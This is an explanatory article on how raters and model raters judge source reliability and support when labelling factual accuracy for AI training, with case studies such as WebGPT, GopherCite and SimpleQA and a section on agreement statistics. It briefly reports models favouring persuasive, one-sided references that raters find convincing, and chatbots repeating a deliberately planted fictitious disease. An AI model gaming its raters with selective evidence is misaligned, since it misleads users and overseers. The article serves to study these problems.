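# How raters judge source reliability when labelling factual accuracy for AI training

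## What is a factual accuracy label, and where does the source enter it?

A factual accuracy label is a recorded judgement that a statement is accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. Companies and research groups that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, collect these labels in bulk because a language model writes equally fluently whether or not its sentences are true. Some labels are used to test how often a model gets its facts right, and others are used to train it, which changes what it writes later. A person who gives labels is called a rater. Often another language model gives the labels instead, and is called a model rater.

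Raters seldom know the answer beforehand. A rater judging a sentence about algae in lakes will look it up, find several pages and have to decide which to believe. A source is anything the rater consults as evidence, and the label depends on which sources the rater believes as well as on the sentence.

### From an answer to a label

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) sampled questions that real users had put to Gemini, together with the chatbot's answers from late 2023 and early 2024. A program split the answers into sentences, and the researchers kept 1,918 of these for checking. In an invented but typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, the answer gives phosphorus and nitrogen as the cause, and the sentence to be rated is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater sees the full answer because the sentence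 alone doesn't identify the elements.

The rater then searches the web and picks a label: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. Raters can also mark a sentence as containing nothing to check, or skip it. A single claim counts as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, and a sentence with several claims counts as accurate only if all of them are. An opinion or a recommendation counts as accurate if it is reasonable and widely held.

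The source enters through the word "reputable". A rater who finds a page that contradicts the sentence has to decide whether the page is reputable, because a sentence that a reputable page contradicts cannot be labelled accurate. The rater can ignore a page that isn't reputable, and the finished label is a single word that doesn't show which pages the rater ignored.

In other projects, the researchers decide which sources to trust before any rating starts, and a model rater only checks answers against those sources. The model rater in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares each answer with passages from a store of "reliable documents". In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model rater marks claims SUPPORT or REFUTE against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

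The labels vary too. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) uses AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims with four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence. A rater with only two labels has to give a contested claim one of them, even if neither fits.

### Testing and training

A reference label is the answer against which a rater's label is checked. In the study by Jain and colleagues, three raters with special training in fact-checking marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The study's figure of 75.1% for the average accuracy of ordinary raters working without help therefore means that their labels matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time. The researchers checked some of the reference labels and found them very accurate, but the specialists, like the ordinary raters, had to decide what to believe.

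The simplest way to use the label in training is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Train for Truth* scores an answer 1 if the model rater finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds one. As written, the formula also gives an answer a 1 when the retrieved documents don't address its claims at all.

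Raters can also teach by example. Jain and colleagues had people write out complete fact checks, with searches, quotations and reasoning, and trained a version of Gemini to imitate them. The resulting model was itself a rater, trained to copy any habits those people had in choosing websites.

Raters' judgements can also influence training indirectly, through a reward model. This is a separate model that learns from the judgements to score answers, and its scores then guide further training. One reason to use a reward model is speed. The standard way to check a long answer, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes it, is to break it into single claims, retrieve documents for each and have a language model compare the two. This is too slow to do live during training, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses its SUPPORT and REFUTE labels to train a truthfulness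 reward model. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained theirs on people's choices between pairs of answers with references attached. In either case, the reward model is trained as if the judgements were correct, even when a rater has trusted an unreliable website.

### Truth, support, reliability and credibility

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a source's support for a statement separately from the statement's truth, since the two are easily confused. A statement *s*, understood as of a particular time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". *P* does not have to be right. The researchers deliberately avoid ruling on factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measurement.

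Their running example also shows how a claim can be true but unsupported. The claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) supports the claim, because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates. Without the date of birth, the passage no longer supports the claim, even though the claim is still true.

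The opposite case, a claim that is supported but false, was in the news in September 2026. According to *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a report by the Slovak broadcaster ta3, Swedish scientists invented a disease, gave it symptoms, a history and scientific texts, and put it all online. Leading chatbots treated the disease as real and gave health advice about it. A rater who checked that advice against the planted texts could have found good support for it.

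In some rating tasks, raters judge only whether evidence supports a sentence, so a positive label means only that support exists. *RARR* (2022) describes a project in which language models look for evidence and revise text to fit it. Its instructions tell raters to count a sentence as fully attributable if any piece of evidence supports it, even when another piece contradicts it. Under the rule in Jain and colleagues, the same sentence would not be labelled accurate if the contradicting piece were reputable.

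Source reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. A hospital's website could be excellent on broken wrists but out of date on diet. A source with a good record can still get a claim wrong. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) measure how closely models' answers agree with trusted publishers on contested questions. They distinguish this from truthfulness because "even trusted publishers make mistakes".

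Perceived credibility is how far a rater believes a source. To know how reliable the source is, the rater would need a record of how often its past claims were correct, and hardly anyone has one. Raters instead rely on a familiar name, a professional-looking page, an author's title, or perhaps a memory of an earlier mistake. The label therefore reflects the source's perceived credibility, and its accuracy depends on how closely that credibility matches the source's reliability.

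The word "source" is also ambiguous. It can mean a document, its author or the outlet that published it, so a rater who calls a source "reliable" or "unreliable" could mean any of the three. They can look quite different, as with a 2020 paper by Jack James on caffeine in pregnancy. The outlet is *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. The author is a psychology professor at Reykjavik University (Advisory Board, 2020). The RCM, the British midwives' professional body, objects in *Caffeine in pregnancy* (2020) that the document is a "narrative review", with no established search process to make sure the studies in it are good. The journal's publisher, however, describes database searches that turned up 1,261 articles, which James cut down to 48.

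### A cup or two of coffee

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that "a cup or two of coffee a day is safe in pregnancy", and a rater has three documents open.

One is official advice from the NHS, Britain's health service. *Foods to avoid in pregnancy*, last reviewed on 15 June 2026, sets a limit of 200 mg of caffeine a day. It puts a cup of instant coffee at 100 mg and warns that filter and coffee-shop coffee can contain more. Another is from the parenting website KidsHealth. *Is it OK to Drink Coffee During Pregnancy?*, reviewed in January 2023, advises that one or two cups are usually OK, and equates 200 mg with two 6-ounce cups or one 12-ounce cup.

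The third is James's review, which came out on 24 August 2020. BMJ Group's *No safe level of caffeine consumption for pregnant women and would-be mothers*, the publisher's press release, reports that 32 of 42 findings from observational studies linked caffeine to a higher risk of harm, as did 14 of 17 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). James concludes that pregnant women should be advised to avoid caffeine. The release includes the caveat that observational studies can't establish causation. Nausea in early pregnancy is a sign that the pregnancy is going well, and it puts women off coffee, so women with healthier pregnancies may drink less coffee even if coffee does no harm.

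Three careful raters could label the chatbot's sentence in three ways.

The first rater labels the sentence **accurate**. Two cups at 100 mg make 200 mg, which is within the NHS limit, and KidsHealth gives nearly the same advice in nearly the same words. This rater knows about James but doesn't count a narrative review as reputable contradictory evidence against standing medical guidance. The rater can also cite a specialist who wrote, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, that the data do not show with any certainty that low doses are harmful. If the sentence is a recommendation, it also passes as reasonable and widely held.

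The second rater labels the claim **disputed**. James's paper was peer reviewed, and another narrative review, *The Fetal Effect of Maternal Caffeine Consumption During Pregnancy* (Dube, Kar and colleagues, 2025), also reports effects at doses well below 200 mg. Akron Children's (2026), a children's hospital, tells its readers that less than 200 mg is acceptable under current guidelines and that recent reviews suggest there may be no safe amount. This rater thinks that leaving James out because official bodies disagree with James would mean deciding the dispute while claiming only to report it.

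The third rater chooses **inaccurate** without relying on James. The chatbot didn't specify a cup size or brewing method. The Northern Ireland government's nidirect page, *Foods to avoid in pregnancy*, lists 140 mg of caffeine for a mug of filter coffee, so two mugs contain 280 mg and exceed the official limit. Ireland's health service, the HSE, equates 200 mg with two cups of instant coffee but only one cup of filtered or brewed coffee. This rater trusts official advice as much as the first rater does, but they disagree about what "a cup or two" covers, so arguing about which sources are reliable would not settle their disagreement.

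Reading more sources doesn't obviously settle the question. *WHO recommendations on maternal health* (World Health Organization, 2025) advises cutting down only above 300 mg a day, a limit that even the two mugs of filter coffee don't exceed. The American obstetricians' college (ACOG, 2010) concluded that less than 200 mg a day does not appear to be a major cause of miscarriage or premature birth, and left the effect on the baby's growth undetermined. That is a much weaker claim than "safe". Taken literally, "less than 200" also excludes two cups of exactly 100 mg each. *Maternal Caffeine Intake on Fetal and Childhood Outcomes*, a systematic review (Rovner, Wagner and colleagues, October 2026), restates the college's position as a claim that such amounts do not cause miscarriage or preterm birth. A rater who relied on the review without opening the original would think the college had made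 a firmer claim than it did.

Rovner and colleagues found 17 studies that met their criteria. Several linked higher intake to lower birth weight, but others found no significant association after adjusting for factors such as smoking, and the reviewers conclude that the overall effect remains unclear. So there is plenty of evidence both for and against the chatbot's sentence, and whether it is true is an open question.

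Raters agree when they give a sentence the same label, but that label may still be wrong. If all three raters had stopped at the KidsHealth page, they might well have agreed, but whether they were right would still have depended on caffeine's actual effects.

In the scoring that Jain and colleagues use, "disputed" counts as inaccurate, so the sentence fails by two labels to one. Under the method of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the outcome would depend on which documents the researchers had put in their store. The sentence would probably get a 1 if the store held only the NHS and KidsHealth pages. If it also held James's review, the sentence would probably get a 0, and the model would learn to stop saying it.

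## How do labelling instructions tell raters which sources to trust?

The three raters in the coffee example had no instructions about James's review, so each followed their own rule. Research groups that collect labels in bulk write instructions to prevent this, but the instructions vary widely. One group told its raters to treat Wikipedia as always correct. Another asked raters to judge every source themselves, and a third threw out questions on which its raters couldn't agree.

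OpenAI's WebGPT project of 2021 is a useful early case because the researchers wrote openly about how unsure they were. WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web through Bing, open pages and quote from them. The system stored each quotation with the page's title and domain name, and the answer cited the quotations as references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

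### How WebGPT's raters compared two answers

Nakano and colleagues gave the raters seven steps for comparing a pair of answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer, along with the passages it cites.
3. Judge how far each reference that the answer depends on can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how much support it has and how relevant it is.
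5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they do support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and decide which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters may disagree about which references are reliable. For example, a rater who trusts KidsHealth would mark "a cup or two of coffee a day is safe in pregnancy" as supported, while a rater who doesn't trust parenting websites would mark it unsupported unless they thought it was common knowledge.

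The raters judged the references that the model quoted. They did not have to do their own research, which the researchers thought would be "difficult and subjective". If the model had found a page that contradicted its answer but had not quoted it, the procedure would not have shown that page to the rater.

WebGPT's browser also hid all search results and links from Reddit and Quora. The researchers did this to stop the model from copying answers, not because they judged internet forums unreliable. The questions came from Reddit, where people had often already answered them.

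A comparison took about ten minutes on average, which is slow for labelling work. OpenAI paid by the hour, so raters lost no money by reading carefully. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active of the 56 raters provided about half of the project's data, so the data depended heavily on a few people's opinions about websites.

To check the raters' work, the researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If one person called the answers equally good and the other picked a winner, the researchers counted this as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins to choose between A and B would agree 50% of the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. These rates are for whole comparisons, which depend on clarity and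 usefulness as well as evidence, so they don't show how often two raters trusted the same reference.

The researchers used very little of this procedure's output to train the model. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and could skip everything except the final choice in the rest. The researchers trained the reward model on the final choice alone, and even merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

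A rater's distrust of a website could affect training only by changing which answer won the comparison. The instructions told raters to consider unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question, but raters were free to use their own judgement. The reward model received the same label whether an answer lost because it cited a bad website or because it rambled. OpenAI announced that raters preferred the best model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time, "with a similar level of factual accuracy", so they apparently preferred the model's answers for reasons other than accuracy.

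The WebGPT researchers wrote that they had made "a number of difficult judgment calls", including how to rate the trustworthiness of sources, and that they did not expect everyone to agree with them. They added that the model had not learned much of this nuance. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, which the researchers gave as an example of quoting an unreliable source. They expected such decisions to matter more as AI systems improved, and called for cross-disciplinary research to find better criteria.

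### Asking "is it supported?" instead of "is it true?"

WebGPT's raters judged whether sources supported claims because it is hard to judge whether claims are true. To check a technical claim, such as one about caffeine and birth weight, a rater would have to read and weigh the medical literature, but the rater only has to read a quoted passage to see whether it supports the claim. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging support gives more accurate labels. They argue that it also makes labels more consistent, because a research group can write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a passage but not for finding out whether any given claim is true. A project needs fewer labels when they are more consistent.

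In the same project, raters had little guidance on judging truth when they compared WebGPT with popular Reddit answers. The researchers removed the references and hired new raters for this comparison. Their short instructions included using a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious, but didn't cover which search results to believe. An answer also counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable as the current US president. The researchers considered these comparisons less meaningful than the main ones, partly because it was harder to know what criteria the raters were using.

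Raters who judge whether an answer is supported rely on evidence the model picked. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. For the coffee question, one answer could call two cups safe and quote KidsHealth, while another could call no amount safe and quote James's review. A rater who saw either answer alone could reasonably mark it as supported, although the two contradict each other.

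WebGPT could favour one-sided evidence without anyone intending it. Its best version produced 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Some of those answers will have used persuasive pages and missed ones with conflicting evidence. If raters tend to prefer such answers, the reward model will score them highly and the selection will consistently favour them. The researchers saw early signs of one-sidedness in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

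Raters would catch some of these cases if they also had to look for reputable evidence against a claim, but they would then have to do the research that WebGPT's raters did not have to do.

### TruthfulQA's standard of truth

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked about truth instead. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A claim counts as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". "Libras have friendly personalities" therefore counts as false, because only someone who accepts astrology would call it true.

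This standard defines truth, but a rater still needs sources to find out what is true. Lin and colleagues compare their standard to those of scientific articles and Wikipedia. They made most of their decisions about sources before any rating began. For each question, they took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and collected false ones, partly by searching for misconceptions and conspiracy theories on the subject. About 80% of the models' answers closely matched an answer already on the list. Another 19% or so were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which sources can't help to assess. They had to look for evidence for only the remaining 1% or so, using sites like Wikipedia and Our World in Data.

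The scoring also kept small disagreements from changing the result. Raters gave each answer one of 13 labels with fixed scores, including 1 for a true fact, 0.9 for "mostly true", 0.8 for a qualified truth and 0.1 for a mixture of true and false. Anything at 0.5 or above counted as true, so if one rater chose "true" and another chose "mostly true", they would produce the same result.

To find out whether outsiders would accept their answers, the researchers recruited two people. One chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and differed from the researchers on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. Both spent less than two minutes per question, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches were simple mistakes. They put real disagreement at 3–4% for the first person and 2% for the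 second. From these results, they roughly estimated that people who had read the instructions would disagree with them on 2–6% of questions. This estimate doesn't account for their rewording of 43 questions to make them less ambiguous.

That is far less disagreement than in WebGPT, but the tasks are very different. The first person only had to choose between two answers, and many of the questions concern well-known myths already debunked in print. The estimate also rests on two people and on the researchers' own opinion of which mismatches were mistakes. Two minutes is enough to find a page about broken mirrors, but hardly enough to discover that a recent review had overstated what the American obstetricians concluded about caffeine.

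### DeepMind's raters: believe the quotation

DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation counted as support only if it convinced the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer was unsupported if the rater needed any further information or knew that the answer was false.

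Under the instructions, raters had almost no choice of sources. They were not allowed to use Google or any other outside tool. They saw the title of the page but not its web address, and the instructions included the sentence "For this task, assume that Wikipedia is always correct."

The researchers didn't believe this assumption themselves. They wrote that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that a list of approved sources would not solve the problem because no list could cover every claim of interest. Professional ratings of news outlets have the same limit, since they don't cover claims from hospitals or hobbyists. The assumption was a simplification that let raters concentrate on the quotation. For many questions, the system itself used whatever pages Google returned.

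For another comparison in the same project, which used answers from Reddit, the researchers gave raters nearly the opposite instruction. These raters could see web addresses but were told not to open the pages. They could consider how reliable each page was likely to be, but only from its address or title, so they were judging perceived credibility.

Menick and colleagues also selected raters who agreed with them. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only the 24 who matched the researchers at least 85% of the time stayed. Three more rounds brought the total to 113 "super raters", who provided all of the training data. Selecting raters this way makes labels more consistent, but it excludes people with a different idea of good evidence and can't correct the researchers' own mistakes.

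GopherCite provides the clearest measurement of the gap between how many answers are supported and how many are true. The researchers asked the system TruthfulQA's questions. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported, but raters who instead saw TruthfulQA's lists of true and false answers judged only 22.4% truthful. For example, the system answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

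Raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true. They marked the answers as supported because, in a sense, the quotes did support them. The researchers see a deeper problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a true answer would have had nothing to quote. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to draw out false answers, so the gap between supported and true is probably much smaller on ordinary questions, but better raters alone would not close it.

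WebGPT did much better on the same questions, with 75% of its answers true. Nakano and colleagues attribute this partly to their instructions, which told raters to prefer reliable sources, and partly to Bing, which filters its results. They may be right, but WebGPT and GopherCite differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from the two scores how much the instructions contributed.

Raters of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from later in 2022, saw a single fragment of a search result, up to about 500 characters around the search engine's snippet. They judged whether each response was plausible and whether the evidence convinced them that it was correct. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on Sparrow, defines a correct statement roughly as one whose every factual claim is backed by common sense or a trustworthy source, but adds that the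 researchers did not investigate the trustworthiness of sources. Each rater therefore had to decide what counted as trustworthy, with one short excerpt as evidence.

The Sparrow researchers did not block forums, and they report that the model often found convincing search results to support medical and financial advice that their rules forbade it to give. Raters judged 78% of its responses with evidence to be plausible and supported, but the researchers stress that such responses are not necessarily correct.

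Raters were inconsistent even about whether a claim needed a source. Before seeing a response, they decided whether the chatbot, Sparrow, should search the internet for evidence. In 7% of cases they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, and in about half of those they changed their minds after reading the response. People differ on what counts as "common sense" or "common knowledge", and the same person's view can apparently change within a short time.

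Sparrow's raters, like GopherCite's, were native English speakers in Britain with at least an undergraduate degree. DeepMind's policy was to pay them at least the local living wage. They did a tutorial and had to pass comprehension checks. Even so, when they chose the best of three responses, they agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. As with WebGPT, these figures measure agreement on preferences in general, not on trust in sources.

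### Keeping only the questions that have one answer

Another way to avoid arguments about sources is to avoid questions that cause them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each of which is supposed to have a single indisputable answer. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

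The person who wrote a question had to supply an answer and a link to a page supporting it. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched, which would tend to exclude questions with disputed answers, such as "Is coffee safe in pregnancy?" The pages the two people used also had to come from at least two different websites.

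The rules do not name any acceptable sources. They rely on the idea that two people working separately with different websites are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a sensible precaution, but websites copy from one another, so a question can pass the test with one page from Wikipedia and another whose author got the fact from Wikipedia. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions. The next most common source, a collection of fan-written encyclopedias called Fandom, was used for 410.

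As a check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of their answers didn't match the reference answers. The researchers reviewed these by hand. In 15 cases the automatic grader had made a mistake, in seven the third person had given an incomplete answer, and in six that person had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 mismatches were caused by faults in the questions or reference answers, which gives an error rate of about 3%. Some of these faults were conflicts between reputable sources. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If the reference label follows one site, a model that gives the other site's date is marked wrong.

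*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. It removes duplicate sources, reconciles conflicting ones, and keeps only questions whose reference pages fit their publishers' preferences about crawling, the automatic copying of web pages. The crawling rule is unrelated to reliability, because a publisher that objects to AI companies crawling its site may be as accurate as any other. Its pages are still less likely to become evidence for a reference label.

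Another recent test relies on Wikipedia for a similarly practical reason. *FACTS Parametric*, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), measures what models remember from their training, and Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer in the test. It uses Wikipedia because models have probably seen it during training, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a failure of memory. This makes the test fairer to models, but the test would repeat any errors in the Wikipedia text it relies on.

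Some researchers keep conflicts between sources and have people resolve them. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) asked raters to look at Google results that gave different answers to the same question and decide which was correct. In one example they found three possible answers and chose 0.615 Earth years, because it was "validated by most trustworthy sources". This could mean that most of the trustworthy sources gave that figure, or that the most trustworthy ones did, and the two rules can lead to different answers. The researchers then trained language models on written explanations like this one.

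### What each set of rules settles

The table sets out what the researchers decided in advance and what they left to the people giving or checking the labels.

| Rules | What the researchers fixed | What they left to raters |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Raters judge the references the model quotes; a claim needs a reliable reference or must be common knowledge | Which references are reliable, what is common knowledge, and how much either matters to the final choice |
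| TruthfulQA (Lin and colleagues) | Literal truth as the standard; lists of true and false answers; a score for each label | Which label fits, and which source to use for the few answers that match nothing on the lists |
| GopherCite, main task (Menick and colleagues) | No outside research; Wikipedia is always correct | Whether the quotation is convincing enough |
| Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*) | One short search excerpt as evidence | Whether the excerpt is convincing, and whether to trust where it came from |
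| SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) | Two matching answers, with pages from at least two websites | Which pages to believe |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Reconciled sources; reference pages that fit publishers' crawling preferences | Nothing about sources: the creators chose between conflicting ones |
| *FACTS Parametric* (*The FACTS Leaderboard*) | Wikipedia must support every answer | Nothing about which source to trust |

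## How is agreement between raters measured, and how high is it?

Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items two raters label the same way, out of all the items they both label. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, but some of those matches were luck. Raters guessing at random would match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three, so a project with fewer labels gets more agreement by chance.

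Raters agree by chance more often when one label is much more common than the other. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so raters who agreed on 90% of items would be doing slightly worse than chance.

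### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters actually reach:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

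Two raters who judge 100 sources might agree on 85 of them, whether the sources are mostly reliable or more mixed.

| | Mostly reliable collection | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "reliable" | 80 | 43 |
| Both say "unreliable" | 5 | 42 |
| Only rater A says "reliable" | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater B says "reliable" | 7 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 78% | 50% |
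| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly reliable collection, rater A says "reliable" 88 times and rater B 87 times. By chance, they would both say "reliable" for 76.56% of sources (0.88 × 0.87) and both say "unreliable" for 1.56% (0.12 × 0.13), a total of 78.1%. Their actual agreement is 6.9 points above chance, out of a possible 21.9, so kappa is 0.31. In the mixed collection, they use the two labels about equally, so chance agreement is 50%. Their actual agreement is 35 points above that, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.70.

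The difference is clearer among the sources rated unreliable. In the mostly reliable collection, 20 sources were rated unreliable by at least one rater, but the raters agreed on only five of them. In the mixed collection, they agreed on 42 of 57. The labels from the mostly reliable collection are therefore of little use for weeding out bad sources.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). For the mostly reliable collection, the 200 pooled labels comprise 175 "reliable" and 25 "unreliable". Two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ about 22% of the time, while the raters differed 15% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, or about 0.32. For the mixed collection it is 0.70. Alpha and kappa are close here because one rater uses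 each label about as often as the other does.

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items. On ordered scales, it can also count "very reliable" against "fairly reliable" as a smaller disagreement than "very reliable" against "unreliable". Weighted kappa does the same for two raters by giving partial credit when their labels are close.

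Measured agreement depends on how much credit near misses get. For one set of labels from four raters, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.74 if all mismatches count equally, 0.82 if the labels are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale.

### The problem of rare labels

The raters of the mostly reliable collection might be just as skilled as those of the mixed collection, and have a low kappa only because they met fewer bad sources. Statisticians use the term "kappa paradox" for low kappa despite high raw agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is rare. AC1 is 0.81 for the mostly reliable collection and 0.70 for the mixed one, which reverses the order that kappa gives.

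In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a point was correct 84.7% of the time for human reviews and 87.6% for AI reviews. Kappa differed much more, at 0.12 for human reviews and 0.47 for AI reviews, while AC1 was 0.81 and 0.84.

Which question appears hardest depends on the measure. For the human reviews, the experts agreed only 60.2% of the time when rating a point's significance on a three-level scale, but kappa for significance was 0.34, well above the 0.12 for correctness. The researchers consider significance the most subjective question. Raw agreement and AC1 support this view, but kappa for the human reviews suggests the opposite. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues,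 2026) reports the same kind of reversal. Its reviewers agreed more often on an answer's language quality (77.2%) than on whether it answered the question (65.9%), but kappa was lower for language quality (0.14 against 0.23).

Kappa and alpha are also unstable when a label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raters agreed on more than 85% of labels in each set, but alpha was below 0.45. The researchers warn that with only 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically. In the worked example, if rater A changes one "reliable" to match rater B's "unreliable", kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.38 in the mostly reliable collection but only from 0.70 to 0.72 in the mixed one.

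Researchers often translate kappa into words, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. James points out that not everyone accepts these cut-offs. The cut-offs also mean different things in different collections, because kappa depends on how common each label is. A table of counts like the one above is more informative than any single coefficient, but few papers print such a table.

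### Agreement on different questions

Raters agree most on things they can check just by looking. The evaluation of MUSE, an AI system that writes corrections to misleading posts on X, shows this well because the same people answered many different questions. For *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*, Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recruited people with fact-checking experience to rate corrections from MUSE, GPT-4 and ordinary users of X. The ten who finished had done three practice tasks with feedback. They worked in five pairs, and each person rated the corrections to 26 or 27 posts. The two people in each pair had only seven posts in common, so the agreement figures come from about 35 posts, with around four corrections each.

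The experts agreed most on whether they could open a link in a correction, which they only had to click to check (weighted kappa 0.79). Agreement was lower on several other criteria, including credibility and the factuality of the correction's text, with weighted kappas between 0.28 and 0.40, which Zhou and colleagues class as fair. For a link's relevance to the text, the researchers report raw agreement of 0.81 instead of kappa because the labels were so lopsided. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with the 0.79 for opening links.

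The answer options may have made credibility harder to agree on. Experts had to grade the page and its publisher together. The top three grades are for pages whose content appears to be backed up by facts, and the two low grades are for pages where both the content and the source are questionable, so no grade fits a doubtful article in a normally careful newspaper. The two low grades differ only in whether the correction warned readers about the link, which doesn't affect how credible the link is.

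Model raters also have trouble with unclear questions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six language models check the citations in a long report on 25 varied topics. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the report's claims. For each of 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page, the models judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The models did not have to judge whether the page was reliable.

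The models disagreed on relevance for 263 pairs (42%) and on support for 115 (18%). They disagreed about relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but didn't match the claim's facts. For example, one claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, as a finite sum, but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. Leung and colleagues count the textbook as relevant but not as support. However, their instructions for judging relevance also asked whether the page provided supporting information, so a model could reasonably have answered no to both questions, and two models that read the textbook the same way could still have labelled it differently.

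The models split far more often on relevance than on support, but the average kappa between pairs of models was similar, at 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support. One reason is that a single dissenter breaks unanimity even though ten of the 15 pairs of models still agree. This happened in 44% of the splits. Chance probably matters as well. When eight models, including two of the original six, took the finished test, they passed between 43% and 72% of pages as relevant. If the original six divided their labels as evenly as that, they would have matched less often by chance on relevance than on support, where only 18.4% of the reference labels were passes. The same rate of agreement would then produce a higher kappa on relevance. All of these figures come from one document that the researchers made difficult on purpose, so models may well split less often on ordinary citations.

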